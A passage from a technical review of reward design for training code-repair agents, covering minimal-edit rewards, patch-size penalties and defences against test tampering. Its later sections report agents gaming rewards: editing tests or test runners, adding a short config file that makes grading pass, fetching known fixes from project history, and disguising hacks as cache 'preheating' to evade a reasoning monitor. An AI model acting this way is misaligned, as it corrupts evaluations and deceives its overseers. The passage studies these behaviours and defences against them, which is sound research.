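| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2 | 0.002 | 45.8 | −0.008 | 17.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2 | 0.100 | 78.0 | 0.107 | 25.7 |
| DPO | 75.2 | 0.021 | 78.7 | 0.092 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 0.046 | 78.2 | 0.050 | 33.2 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model was excellent at undoing the script's 14 alterations but poor at most other things. Its pass rate on new faults halved, and its general programming score fell by almost half. Its edits on new faults were only slightly larger than the smallest fix, but that measurement covers only the repairs that worked, which were a minority.

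The other three methods fix about the same share of unseen faults. DPO and reinforcement learning differ by half a percentage point, or two programs in 400. The three methods differ in how well they keep edits small on those faults. DPO's excess more than quadruples on new faults, while reinforcement learning's hardly changes. Reinforcement learning is also the only method that did not lower the LiveCodeBench score.

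Some of that last advantage may come from the training settings. Zhu and colleagues did not search thoroughly for the best settings, and they gave the three other methods a learning rate ten times as high, so larger updates may have caused part of those methods' loss of programming ability. The number of repairs per program doesn't explain the smaller edits. Reinforcement learning reached an excess of 0.030 with eight repairs instead of 16, and 0.046 with four. Since fewer samples should not make the edits smaller, differences of about 0.02 between single runs probably mean little.

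A second comparison, with exactly one fault in every training and test program, includes the original model as an untrained baseline. Reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, as the reward was designed to do, but barely improved repair, raising the pass rate only from 74.5% to 75.3%. DPO produced even smaller edits, with an excess of 0.013, but its pass rate dropped to 64.0%.

### Why rewarding small edits alone nearly works

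Zhu and colleagues also changed the reward and measured the results on unseen faults.

| Reward | Pass rate (%) | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5 | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0 | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row, which was rewarded for small edits and got no credit for passing the tests, repairs more programs than one trained on correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to how they built the data. Each training program is a working program with a few small alterations, so a correct solution is always one with minimal edits, and rewarding small edits steers the model towards it.

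There must be some limit to this, because the smallest possible edit is no edit, and a model that always returned the faulty program would repair nothing. Zhu and colleagues do not give the formula for this row. If they dropped only the 0.1 for a pass and kept the −0.2 for a failure, the tests would still separate good repairs from bad ones, and the break-even point would be an excess of 0.2 instead of 0.3. That would explain why the model didn't learn to leave every bug in place.

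On either reading, the result depends on every task having a small fix. When a bug needs a new function, or the same correction in six places, the correct program differs more from the faulty one, and pressure towards small edits steers the model away from it. The second row is therefore not evidence that edit size can substitute for correctness in ordinary development work.

Adding cognitive complexity to the reward backfired, and the model added more complexity than it did when rewarded for correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the score is too coarse for such local repairs. Many unnecessary edits, such as renaming variables or rewriting expressions, don't change it.

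### A small adapter and real bugs

Training does not have to change the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. At rank 1, the model's excess on unseen faults was 0.166. At rank 16, the pass rate had levelled off at about 80%, but the excess was 0.087 and still falling. At rank 64, the excess was 0.051, practically the same as with full training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is more a preference about style than a new skill, which fits the nearly unchanged pass rate in the one-fault comparison.

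They also tested the trained models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Training reduced the average size of the 4-billion-parameter model's passing repairs from 51.9 token edits to 35.3, and the excess from 0.114 to 0.060. Training on artificial Python bugs had therefore also made its repairs of real Java bugs smaller. But the model repaired only 7.0% of the bugs, compared with 7.4% before training. A 14-billion-parameter model repaired 14.5%, down from 14.9%, and its edits shrank less. These averages cover only the few real bugs that such small models can fix, presumably the easier ones, so they don't show how the same training would affect a model that can handle harder bugs.

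### PAFT: a supervised route

*PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, April 2026) provides some evidence that models can learn small edits without reinforcement learning, despite the collapse of supervised fine-tuning on unseen faults. The method trains a model on pairs of faulty and corrected programs. It matches the two versions token by token and marks every token of the corrected program that the model could have copied from the faulty one.

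Ordinary fine-tuning adds up the model's prediction error at each token, with equal weight. PAFT gives the copyable tokens twice the weight of the others:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · ℓₜ / Σ *w*ₜ

Here ℓₜ is the error at token *t*, and *w*ₜ is 2 for a copyable token and 1 for any other, so an error on code that should have stayed counts twice as much. PAFT also trains the model to predict the prompt, which contains the faulty code, and presents the pairs in order from the smallest correction to the largest.

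One Defects4J bug needs only a single word changed, from `break` to `continue`. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the nearby condition, moved a function call and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check for empty text. After PAFT, it changed only the one word.

On all of Defects4J, ordinary fine-tuning of this model gave a pass rate of 6.1% and an average edit distance of 93.5 characters, while PAFT gave 10.1% and 80.7. The weighting accounts for much of this difference, since the same recipe with equal weights gave 8.3% and 111.2. With a copying weight of 4, the pass rate fell to 8.2%, probably because the model learned too little from the tokens it had to change. Prompting the untrained model for minimal change raised its pass rate from 5.8% to 8.3% but made its edits slightly longer, from 142.9 to 148.6 characters.

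PAFT was trained on 1,535 corrected programs from a programming-tutoring dataset, yet it improved on the untrained model when tested on bugs from other sources. The narrow list of injected faults may therefore explain much of the collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw, though the two studies used different models, data and tests. PAFT needs only pairs of faulty and corrected code for training, with no test runs. But it treats the one correction in each pair as the right answer, so it also learns any unnecessary edits in that correction.

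Yang and colleagues also asked three annotators to choose the more reasonable of two passing patches. In pairs selected because the measures disagreed, edit distance in characters still matched the annotators' choices well, while the number of changed lines did little better than chance. Most limits on patches to whole repositories count lines, so this result is a reason for caution about them. Yang and colleagues tested PAFT only on repairs within a single file, not on whole repositories, and on Defects4J the model received the name of the faulty file.

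## Size penalties for patches to whole repositories

Zhu and colleagues could compare each repair with a very small known fix because a script had inserted every bug. For tasks built from real pull requests, the only known solution is the patch the developer merged, and usually nobody has checked whether a smaller one would have worked. The right patch size also varies greatly between tasks.

### No standard size for a correct patch

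In *PR4Code* (2026), a dataset of Java and Python pull requests, 75% of the Java changes and 70% of the Python ones affect only one or two files. A few pull requests affect hundreds, which raises the averages to 3.47 and 4.26 files. Line counts are also uneven. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of speed improvements to three Python libraries, has reference patches that range from 3 to 1,424 changed lines, with a median of 39.5. If the reward is 1 for a correct patch minus 0.005 per changed line, the penalty is 0.015 for the smallest of these patches and 7.12 for the largest.

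Dividing by the size of the developer's patch would solve that problem, but the developer's patch may contain much more than the fix. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on C and C++ build failures and found that developers had often mixed the repair with new features, refactoring or tidying. The researchers therefore had a language model delete the unrelated lines from each patch, without adding or rewriting anything, and recompiled the program to check the result. The trimmed patches change a median of three lines and affect at most five files, in repositories with a median of about 308,000 lines. This check only works for build failures, because a trimmed patch can compile and still lack a line that the program needs when it runs.

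A patch that resolves a task is not necessarily the same size as the developer's reference patch. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) ran six agent configurations on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches were typically larger than the reference on FeatBench, which gives no implementation hints, and smaller on FeatureBench, where comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines. On the other three benchmarks the sizes were about equal. Successful patches from the Qwen models changed more than twice as many files as the reference in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. Shayanfar and colleagues call the reference "a comparison point, not a prescribed patch size". Failed patches were smaller than the reference more often than successful ones were, so any reward that favours short patches risks favouring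 failed ones.

### Three yardsticks

Three training methods evaluate patches differently. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) rewards similarity to the developer's patch. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a cap. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) divides the size of the model's edit by the size of the developer's.

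| | SWE-RL | BoostAPR | CROCODIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | February 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Model trained | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Olmo3 7B |
| Training tasks | Bug fixes from GitHub pull requests | SWE-Gym, real issues with runnable tests | 355 edits to single Rust functions |
| Method | GRPO, 16 rollouts per task | PPO, 4 rollouts per task | GRPO, 8 rollouts per task |
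| Length of training | 1,600 steps | 300 steps | 3 passes over the data |
| Tests affect the reward | No | Yes, through a learned reward model | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.0% | 40.7% | Not tested |

PPO, the older method that GRPO derives from, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing rollouts within a group. The two SWE-bench scores are not comparable, because SWE-RL sampled 500 patches for each issue and chose one using generated tests, while BoostAPR submitted a single patch. CROCODIL takes its functions from real pull requests but edits them one at a time, so it provides only indirect evidence about whole repositories.

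### Similarity to the developer's patch

When SWE-RL appeared, running tests across many repositories was expensive, and few repositories came with a ready-made environment for it. Wei and colleagues therefore ran no code during training. The model received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote its edits in one reply. A reply in the wrong format earned −1. Any other reply earned the similarity between its patch and the developer's, as calculated by Python's `difflib.SequenceMatcher`:

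*R* = 2*M* / *T*

Here *M* is the number of characters in matching blocks and *T* is the combined length of the two patches, so identical patches score 1.

Patch length affects this reward only indirectly. A patch that contains all of the developer's text plus an equal amount of additional text scores 0.67. If the additional text is only a tenth as long as the developer's patch, the score is 0.95. A patch that reproduces just half of the developer's text also scores 0.67, so the reward discourages incomplete copies as well as long additions. The model also earns reward for reproducing any refactoring or tidying that the developer happened to include.

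The bigger problem is that a correct fix can look nothing like the developer's. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. In Li, Wang and colleagues' analysis of SWE-bench, 41% of correctly fixed bugs had a patch with less than 50% token overlap with the reference. If one rollout resolves the issue in its own way and scores 0.3, and another copies the developer's patch but gets one comparison operator wrong and scores 0.95, the update favours the broken patch.

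Li, Wang and colleagues also tested such a reward by replacing their test-based reward with BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation. The share of tasks resolved fell from 38.3% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 19.2% to 13.8% on Defects4J. SWE-RL used a different measure with the same weakness as BLEU.

Given the right files and a single attempt, the model trained with SWE-RL still resolved 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 5.4% for the original Llama, which mostly failed to write edits in the required format. The one reward ablation replaced similarity with exact match, so a patch earned 1 only if it was identical to the developer's. The model almost never earned that reward, and its repairs were worse. This shows that partial credit helps but does not isolate the effect of patch size.

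The choice of files in the training prompts may matter more for over-editing. In early experiments, the prompt included only the files that the developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was shown, so Wei and colleagues added relevant files that needed no change. An agent can evidently learn to edit too widely from its training examples, regardless of how the reward treats patch size.

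Tests have since become the usual basis for these rewards. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the primary reward wherever tests are available, and similarity only as an auxiliary signal. *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, uses only the pass-or-fail test reward, so patch size does not affect the reward.

### A deduction with a cap

BoostAPR combines test results with an explicit size penalty. After supervised training on patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed the tests, the model writes four patches for each task. Li, Wang and colleagues run the tests and give each patch a target score:

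*r*\* = *r*_env + γ · *r*_diff, where *r*_diff = −min(η · |Δ|, *r*_max)

The first term combines whether the patch can be applied with the share of tests it passes. In the second term, |Δ| is the size of the edit, η is the penalty per unit of size, *r*_max is the cap and γ sets the weight of the whole penalty. The paper does not give values for η, *r*_max or γ, or specify whether |Δ| counts lines, tokens or characters, so nobody can reproduce the penalty from its description.

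Suppose, hypothetically, that γ is 1, the penalty rate is 0.01 per line and the cap is 0.2. A 5-line patch loses 0.05, while 20-line and 400-line patches both lose 0.2. Lines beyond the first 20 add no penalty, so the penalty doesn't discourage a model from writing 100 lines instead of 50. The advantage of the cap is that a task that needs 1,400 lines is still worth solving, because a correct patch never loses more than 0.2. The formula also needs no reference patch.

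Combining a size penalty with credit for the share of tests passed is risky. Suppose two of a project's 100 tests fail before the fix, and the first term is the share that pass. A one-line edit that fixes nothing and breaks nothing then scores 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, while a correct 30-line patch scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. BoostAPR's actual weights may prevent this, but a size penalty is safe only if fixing the bug is worth clearly more than the largest possible deduction.

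The penalty also reaches the repair model only indirectly, through a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model that Li, Wang and colleagues train to predict the target score. PPO then maximises that prediction. The reward model receives the patch but not the issue, so it has little basis for distinguishing a necessarily long patch from a bloated one. It could also learn to penalise length well beyond the cap if long patches in its training data tended to fail. Giving it the issue as well lowered the final result from 40.7% to 39.4%, perhaps because it then learned to recognise easy issues instead of good patches.

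A second reward model distributes the credit among the changed lines. Its training treats every changed line in a passing patch as a good example, even if the line had nothing to do with the fix, so it does not teach the model to single out unnecessary changes.

Training raised the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified from 17.8% to 40.7%. Supervised training contributed 5.6 percentage points, PPO with the first reward model 14.9 and the line-level model 2.4. None of the ablations removes the size penalty, and the results do not compare patch lengths with and without it, so they provide no evidence that the penalty made patches shorter. One of the failures that Li, Wang and colleagues describe is a patch that was too small because it corrected one file of the plotting library Matplotlib but left out a necessary change in another. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding every affected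 place, which a size penalty does not reduce.

### A ratio to the developer's edit

Zhong and colleagues set out to reduce the changes that models make when they edit code written by other models. They define the size of an edit as

*D* = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

and calculate it for the model's edit (*D*_m) and for the developer's edit to the same function (*D*_h). The size score is

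*R*_sim = 1 / (1 + α · *D*_m / *D*_h), with α = 0.33

An edit the same size as the developer's scores 1/1.33, or 0.75. The developer's edit is only an estimate of the task's size, because another model rewrites the function before the edit. The final reward is the size score multiplied by an execution score, which gives 0.2 for a successful build, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before and still pass, and up to 0.4 for tests that failed before and now pass.

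Because the size score depends on a ratio, the same unnecessary code lowers it much less in a large task. Suppose the developer changed 40 characters on 2 lines, and the model changes 80 characters on 4 lines. *D*_h is 41 × 3 = 123 and *D*_m is 81 × 5 = 405, so the score falls from 0.75 to 0.48. If the developer changed 2,000 characters on 50 lines, the same 40 extra characters and 2 extra lines lower the score only from 0.75 to 0.74. Any tidying in the developer's edit also raises *D*_h, so the model can change more code for the same score. A trimmed reference like the one Li, Su and colleagues made would be stricter, but they used theirs to judge whether a repair had the right effect and did not penalise size.

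GRPO's normalisation can cancel much of this leniency when all eight rollouts in a group are fully correct, just as it amplified PRepair's small penalty. Such groups were probably rare here, because the untrained model passed all the tests on only 12% to 24% of evaluation tasks, depending on which model had written the function.

Multiplying the two scores can also give an unchanged function a higher reward than a correct edit. An unchanged function has a size score of almost 1. If it builds and passes its old tests, its execution score is 0.6, so its reward is just under 0.6. A fully correct edit gets a lower reward than that once *D*_m exceeds about twice *D*_h. Because *D* multiplies characters by lines, an edit reaches that threshold when it is about 1.4 times the size of the developer's in both characters and lines.

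After training, the model returned 19.94% of the functions unchanged. Zhong and colleagues think the size score made it more willing to leave code alone when it did not know how to carry out the request. The incentive to do this can't have applied to every task, since only 19% to 37% of the unchanged functions built successfully. The others probably failed because the rest of the pull request had changed code they depended on. The trained model also missed small but necessary edits. In one function, it kept the old name of a renamed error type, while the untrained model replaced it.

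The next table compares the model before and after training. Edit sizes are in characters, and the middle column covers only tasks that both versions solved.

| Author of the function | Edit size, all tasks | Edit size, both correct | Tasks passing all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 → 233 | 93 → 74 | 16.92 → 19.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 → 201 | 157 → 106 | 16.23 → 18.42 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 376 → 221 | 94 → 96 | 20.00 → 25.33 |
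| Olmo3 7B | 291 → 166 | 106 → 58 | 24.05 → 20.25 |

Edits became roughly half as long overall, but much of that reduction comes from edits that failed or changed nothing. On tasks where both versions succeeded, edits shrank by a fifth on Qwen's functions and by a third on GPT-OSS's, and stayed about the same length on Olmo3.1's. The larger drop in the last row is based on ten tasks or fewer. Success rates rose on functions written by other models and fell on Olmo3 7B's own.

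Zhong and colleagues did not train a version on the execution score alone, so the effect of the size term is uncertain. Some of the untrained model's excess code broke the build, such as an invented type with invalid syntax, and a reward for code that builds would discourage such additions even without a size term. But in the PRepair experiments, training on correctness alone made edits longer, which suggests that the size term did contribute.

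### Hard limits on lines and files

Several published pipelines set numerical limits on the size of developers' pull requests when selecting tasks, but they don't limit the size of the agent's own patch.

*SWE-Fixer* (2025) discards training tasks in which the developer edited more than three non-test files, on the grounds that larger changes are too complex to learn from. CROCODIL accepts pull requests of up to five files. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents for hardware design, requires 20 to 2,000 changed lines in at most 50 files. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a collection of tasks in less common programming languages, allows up to 1,000 files and just under 100,000 characters of code changes, and requires at least five added lines outside the tests. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up large codebases, excludes commits that change more than 500 files or 80,000 lines. Wei and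 colleagues removed pull requests with an extremely large number of changes without stating a threshold.

The minimum sizes could discourage small edits. OriGent's lower limit removes a one-line fix unless the same pull request also changes at least 19 other lines, for instance in tests. An agent trained only on the remaining tasks would rarely see one whose full solution is a single line.

No published training pipeline for repository agents appears to state a maximum number of lines or files for the agent's patch. In November 2026, Goel and colleagues still mentioned rewards for smaller patches only as a possible addition to existing training methods. The closest case is *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which describes a model that suggests edits while a developer types. In training, the model gets a reward of 0 for any suggestion that violates "patch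 length constraints", but the paper does not specify the length.

The Copilot team also tried the opposite incentive, a bonus for suggestions that contained several edits. Some models added trivial comments to get it. The median acceptance rate on an offline test was 30.7% for nine versions trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it. The versions also differed in other ways, but the team dropped the bonus and instead had a language model judge such trade-offs in each suggestion.

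Developers' own patches show roughly what a hard size limit would reject. In *SWE-Fixer*'s data, 73.7% of the fixes change fewer than 100 lines and over 85% change at most 200, so a 99-line limit would exclude about a quarter of these known correct solutions and a 200-line limit would exclude less than 15%. A two-file limit would exclude 25% of the Java pull requests in *PR4Code* and 30% of the Python ones. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to measure the usual patch sizes for their own agent and type of work before adding automatic checks, and they propose no general threshold for rejecting a patch.

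## Keeping agents from changing the tests during training

Published training pipelines rarely limit the size of an agent's patch, but many protect the tests. This protection matters more when short edits earn extra reward. The methods range from telling the agent in the prompt not to change the tests to grading the finished patch in a container the agent has never used.

### From an instruction to a fresh container

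In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of task at once. For code repair, they prompted the agent to "make minimal changes to non-test files" and to leave the test logic unchanged. This combines a request for small edits with a limit on what the agent may edit, but an instruction does not affect the reward, so if an agent weakens a test and its patch passes as a result, the update still reinforces what it did. Agents can also interpret such instructions loosely. In a Django task from *The Verification Horizon*, the agent recalled an instruction that it didn't have to modify any tests, then created a new file in the test directory to reproduce the bug.

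A stronger method is to restore the original test files before grading, so that the agent's edits to them cannot change the result. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline does this for protected test files. It gives a correct fix a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 whether or not the agent edited those files, so tampering earns no reward but also no penalty.

Restoring test files also protects only the files on a list. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in SWE-bench, where the grader resets the test files that the developer's pull request changed but keeps other files that the agent created. Test runners also read configuration files, so a new one can alter the reported results even when every listed test file has been restored. Wang and colleagues showed that adding a nine-line file could make almost every task count as resolved when nothing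 had been fixed. An addition that short would barely increase a penalty based on patch size.

Another option is to keep the tests out of the container while the agent works. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds the hidden tests only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot edit them, or read the expected answers and write code that just returns them. But if the tests then run in the same container, other changes the agent made there, such as installing a package or leaving a process running, could affect the result.

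Zhao and colleagues therefore grade the agent's changes in a fresh container instead of the one it worked in. Their pipeline extracts the agent's source changes as a patch and removes binary content and files that the running environment generated. It then starts the new container from the original image, resets the repository to its starting revision, applies the patch, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Altered packages, leftover processes and edits to the visible tests stay in the old container. Zhang and colleagues also use an isolated environment to grade tasks in which the agent builds a new feature.

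A fresh container does not remove every risk. The patch could bring in a harmful configuration file unless the pipeline also restricts which files a patch may contain. The tests still have to run the agent's code, which could interfere with the results, as in the PHP benchmark described earlier. It is safer to compute the verdict somewhere the agent's code cannot reach.

Strict file rules can also reject legitimate work. The Qwen Team counts changes to dependency versions, timeouts and test selection as tampering with the test runner, but an ordinary fix sometimes needs a newer version of a library. In one of the team's examples, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned to skip certain tests on versions of a library that lacked the feature under test. The agent could have been avoiding failing tests, but a maintainer might also skip them in that situation.

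### Tampering and success in the Qwen Team's rollouts

The Qwen Team measured how often such behaviour occurs and how often it ends in a passing patch. They used an automated review to label seven kinds of shortcut in rollouts by a Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks. The team had already hardened the environment by deleting commits made after the original pull request and cutting off network access for tasks that did not need it.

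| Behaviour | Share of rollouts (%) | Resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100 | 59.99 |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Changing the test runner or its environment | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.78 | 56.39 |
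| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.32 | 72.34 |

The pass rate was 12.7 percentage points below average for rollouts that changed the tests and 18.5 points below average for those that changed the test runner. If tampering had been an easy and reliable way to earn the reward, these rates would probably have been above average. The Qwen Team takes the figures as a sign that hardening has made several known shortcuts less effective.

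Tampering may still have helped, despite these figures. Agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, in which case the comparison is between hard tasks and average ones. Suppose two thirds of the tasks are easy and honest attempts solve 80% of them, while the other third are hard and honest attempts solve only 20%. The overall pass rate for honest attempts is then 60%. If agents tamper only on the hard tasks and pass 47% of the time when they do, tampering more than doubles their chance of passing those tasks, even though its pass rate is 13 points below the overall honest rate.

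There is some evidence that agents behave this way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, three times each. The environment was read-only and had no network access, and Gui had removed every trace of the later fixes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The models typically tried to solve the task first, then searched the repository's history when they got stuck. They were looking for a known fix rather than editing tests, but the same pattern could easily apply to test tampering.

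The team also gives no figures from before the hardening, so its results cannot show that hardening changed anything. Deleting later commits and blocking the network mainly prevent an agent from finding the fix. Neither protects the test files, so a low pass rate after test edits is not evidence for any particular way of enforcing a ban on such edits.

The labels are also broad. The team's example of test tampering is the new file in the Django test directory, which the agent created to reproduce the bug. A rollout with a correct fix and a leftover file of this kind would count as both tampered and resolved, so some of the 47.29% may be legitimate solutions.

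Even so, about 1.7% of all rollouts changed the tests and passed, or roughly one in 34 of those that earned a reward. About one in 18 rewarded rollouts changed the test runner. Training reinforces these rollouts like any other success. Under GRPO, how strongly it does so depends on how other attempts at the same task did, which can't be seen in an average over all tasks. Separating the effect of tampering from the difficulty of the task requires experiments that vary the agent's access to the tests.

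### Copying the known fix

By contrast, the 4.32% of rollouts that retrieved the fix itself passed 72.34% of the time, 12.35 percentage points above the average. In one example, an agent working on software for managing Cloudflare services worked out which pull request had fixed the bug and requested its diff from GitHub. If agents retrieve fixes mainly on hard tasks, the comparison with the average understates how much retrieval helps them.

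No rule about the diff can reliably detect a copied fix, because it need not touch the tests or contain any unnecessary code, and its excess edit distance may be exactly zero. A reward for similarity to the developer's patch, like the one in SWE-RL, would give it the maximum score. A size penalty would also favour it whenever the developer's fix was shorter than what the agent would have written. Only the record of the agent's actions shows where the patch came from.

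The same problem was much larger in an early training run by Zhang and colleagues. On tasks that required a new feature, the agent could find existing implementations in old build files, package archives and other copies of the source code. It used such leaks in 12.33% of all rollouts but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Rollouts that used a leak therefore earned a reward about three and a half times as often as the average rollout. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had found and added protection for the test files.

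Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in pilot runs without restrictions, where agents searched the full project history and public code-hosting sites. Before an agent starts, they now delete commits made after the starting revision, along with the branches and tags that lead to them. For training tasks they keep earlier tags, because some projects use them to build correctly. They also search the record of each rollout for downloads from the original project or access to the commit that contains the fix. If they confirm that the agent retrieved an outside answer, the rollout scores zero even if its patch passes every test.

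### Monitoring the whole rollout

The Qwen Team uses a similar monitor during training. The monitor logs the agent's commands, network requests, use of the version history, opened and edited files, and final patch. It then compares the log with a set of suspicious patterns, each of which specifies the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. If a pattern matches, the team penalizes tokens in that rollout. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of rollouts, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. The team then adds any recurring new shortcut to the set of patterns.

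The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. One has tasks in several programming languages, and the other, SWE-bench Pro, has larger changes. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without monitoring, then the result with it. The last column is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

| Benchmark | Flagged (%) | Passed and flagged (%) | Passed without a flag (%) | All passes (%) |
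|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.49 → 2.13 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 36.49 → 64.98 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.19 → 1.59 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 50.73 → 66.33 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.60 → 0.20 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 33.43 → 50.27 | 54.04 → 50.40 |

With monitoring, flagged behaviour almost disappeared, and the average share of rollouts that passed without a flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the total pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, including by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, so monitoring made the model look worse when judged by tests alone.

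The 20-point gain also partly reflects the scoring, which gives the unmonitored model no credit for a flagged pass, even on a task it could have solved without the shortcut. On SWE-bench Verified, about 80% of its flagged rollouts passed, compared with 75% of the others, so it may often have looked up fixes it did not need. On SWE-bench Pro the difference was larger, 67% against 48%. The team also reports that the share of passes without a flag dropped sharply late in the unmonitored training run but not in the monitored one. This suggests that the monitor prevented a growing dependence on shortcuts rather than just relabeling the results.

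The same monitor set the penalties and decided which passes were clean, so the results would have looked equally good if the model had found a shortcut that no pattern covered. Regular updates reduce that risk but don't replace an independent check. Most of the patterns the team lists concern searches for the original fix, so the results provide little evidence about test tampering.

### Repairing the environment instead of penalising the agent

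A monitor penalises the agent for using a loophole but leaves the loophole open. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that closes loopholes while training continues. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a mixture of examples that included 3,000 solutions that exploited the tests. They then trained it for 160 GRPO steps on 256 Python repositories with eight kinds of weakness, such as editable tests or readable files that contained the answers. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed a separate correctness check.

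Their detector looks for edits to tests and runner settings, reads of data files, interference with the comparison of results, and code that behaves differently when rerun in a clean environment. A suspicious rollout keeps its reward. Meanwhile, a larger model proposes a repair to the environment, for instance by making the tests read-only or running the grader as a separate process. The repair takes effect only if it passes three checks:

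- The task description, function signatures and existing test assertions stay intact.
- The suspicious solution now fails.
- The reference solution and earlier solutions that raised no suspicion still pass.

From then on, the same exploit earns a reward of 0, so it gets a negative advantage in any group that also contains a correct solution. In the most effective version, the system also copies each successful repair to similar repositories.

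Lu and colleagues compared this with three penalties. The first used a language model that read the agent's reasoning and code, the second used one that read only the code, and the third used the detector that triggers repairs. They gave the trained models eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks in unrepaired environments. The pass rates below count only solutions that were really correct.

| Method | Hacks in training (%) | Hacks on new tasks (%) | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
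|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.90 | 83.02 | 9.48 | 21.67 |
| Penalty, reasoning and code | 39.55 | 86.88 | 11.56 | 24.17 |
| Penalty, code only | 0.25 | 0.00 | 17.50 | 39.17 |
| Penalty, detector | 0.14 | 0.00 | 16.04 | 38.33 |
| Repair, one repository at a time | 0.30 | 0.21 | 18.96 | 44.17 |
| Repair, copied to similar repositories | 0.06 | 0.00 | 19.69 | 46.67 |

The penalty that took the agent's reasoning into account failed because the agent learned to disguise its hacks. In one rollout, it described loading the stored answers as "preheating" a cache, and the monitor did not flag it. After step 67, that monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks.

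The other two penalties stopped hacking almost as well as repair did, but the model solved more new tasks after training with repair. With eight attempts, it solved 56 of the 120, compared with 46 after the detector penalty and 47 after the code-only penalty.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to false alarms. The detector flagged some correct solutions only because they were too slow for the clean rerun, and the penalty reduced their reward to zero. The penalty affected more than ten times as many valid solutions as actual hacks. With repair, a false alarm doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The repair model has to find a change that makes the flagged solution fail while the reference still passes, which is normally impossible if both are correct. All 448 repairs that false alarms triggered failed the checks.

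This protection assumes that all correct solutions behave alike in the tests. If a task doesn't specify some behaviour, a new test could reject one valid solution and accept another. Lu and colleagues found no such case, but the risk is more serious in ordinary software projects, where task descriptions are often vague.

Lu and colleagues divided 20 training runs among nearly as many conditions, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the ten-task gap. Their model was also small and wrote each solution in a single reply, whereas a coding agent can run commands and change its environment over many steps.

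Much of the benefit also came from protecting many repositories early. When the repair model worked only before training, it fixed nine of the 256 repositories, and hacking remained as common as with no protection. Copying those early repairs to similar repositories protected 192 of them. Hacking then fell to 0.05%, and the trained model solved 50 of the new tasks. With repair during training as well, it solved six more. Wang and colleagues also made repairs in advance, alternating attacks and fixes, and reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws.

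Locking the tests does not help when there are too few of them. Lu and colleagues ran another experiment on 32 repositories with read-only tests and a separate grading process, but only two or three test cases per task. In one task, the public examples used the inputs 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. The model's code returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The patch changed no protected files, so a rule against test edits would have allowed it. Adding tests for such cases during training reduced the hacking rate on these repositories from 22.3% to 2.1%.

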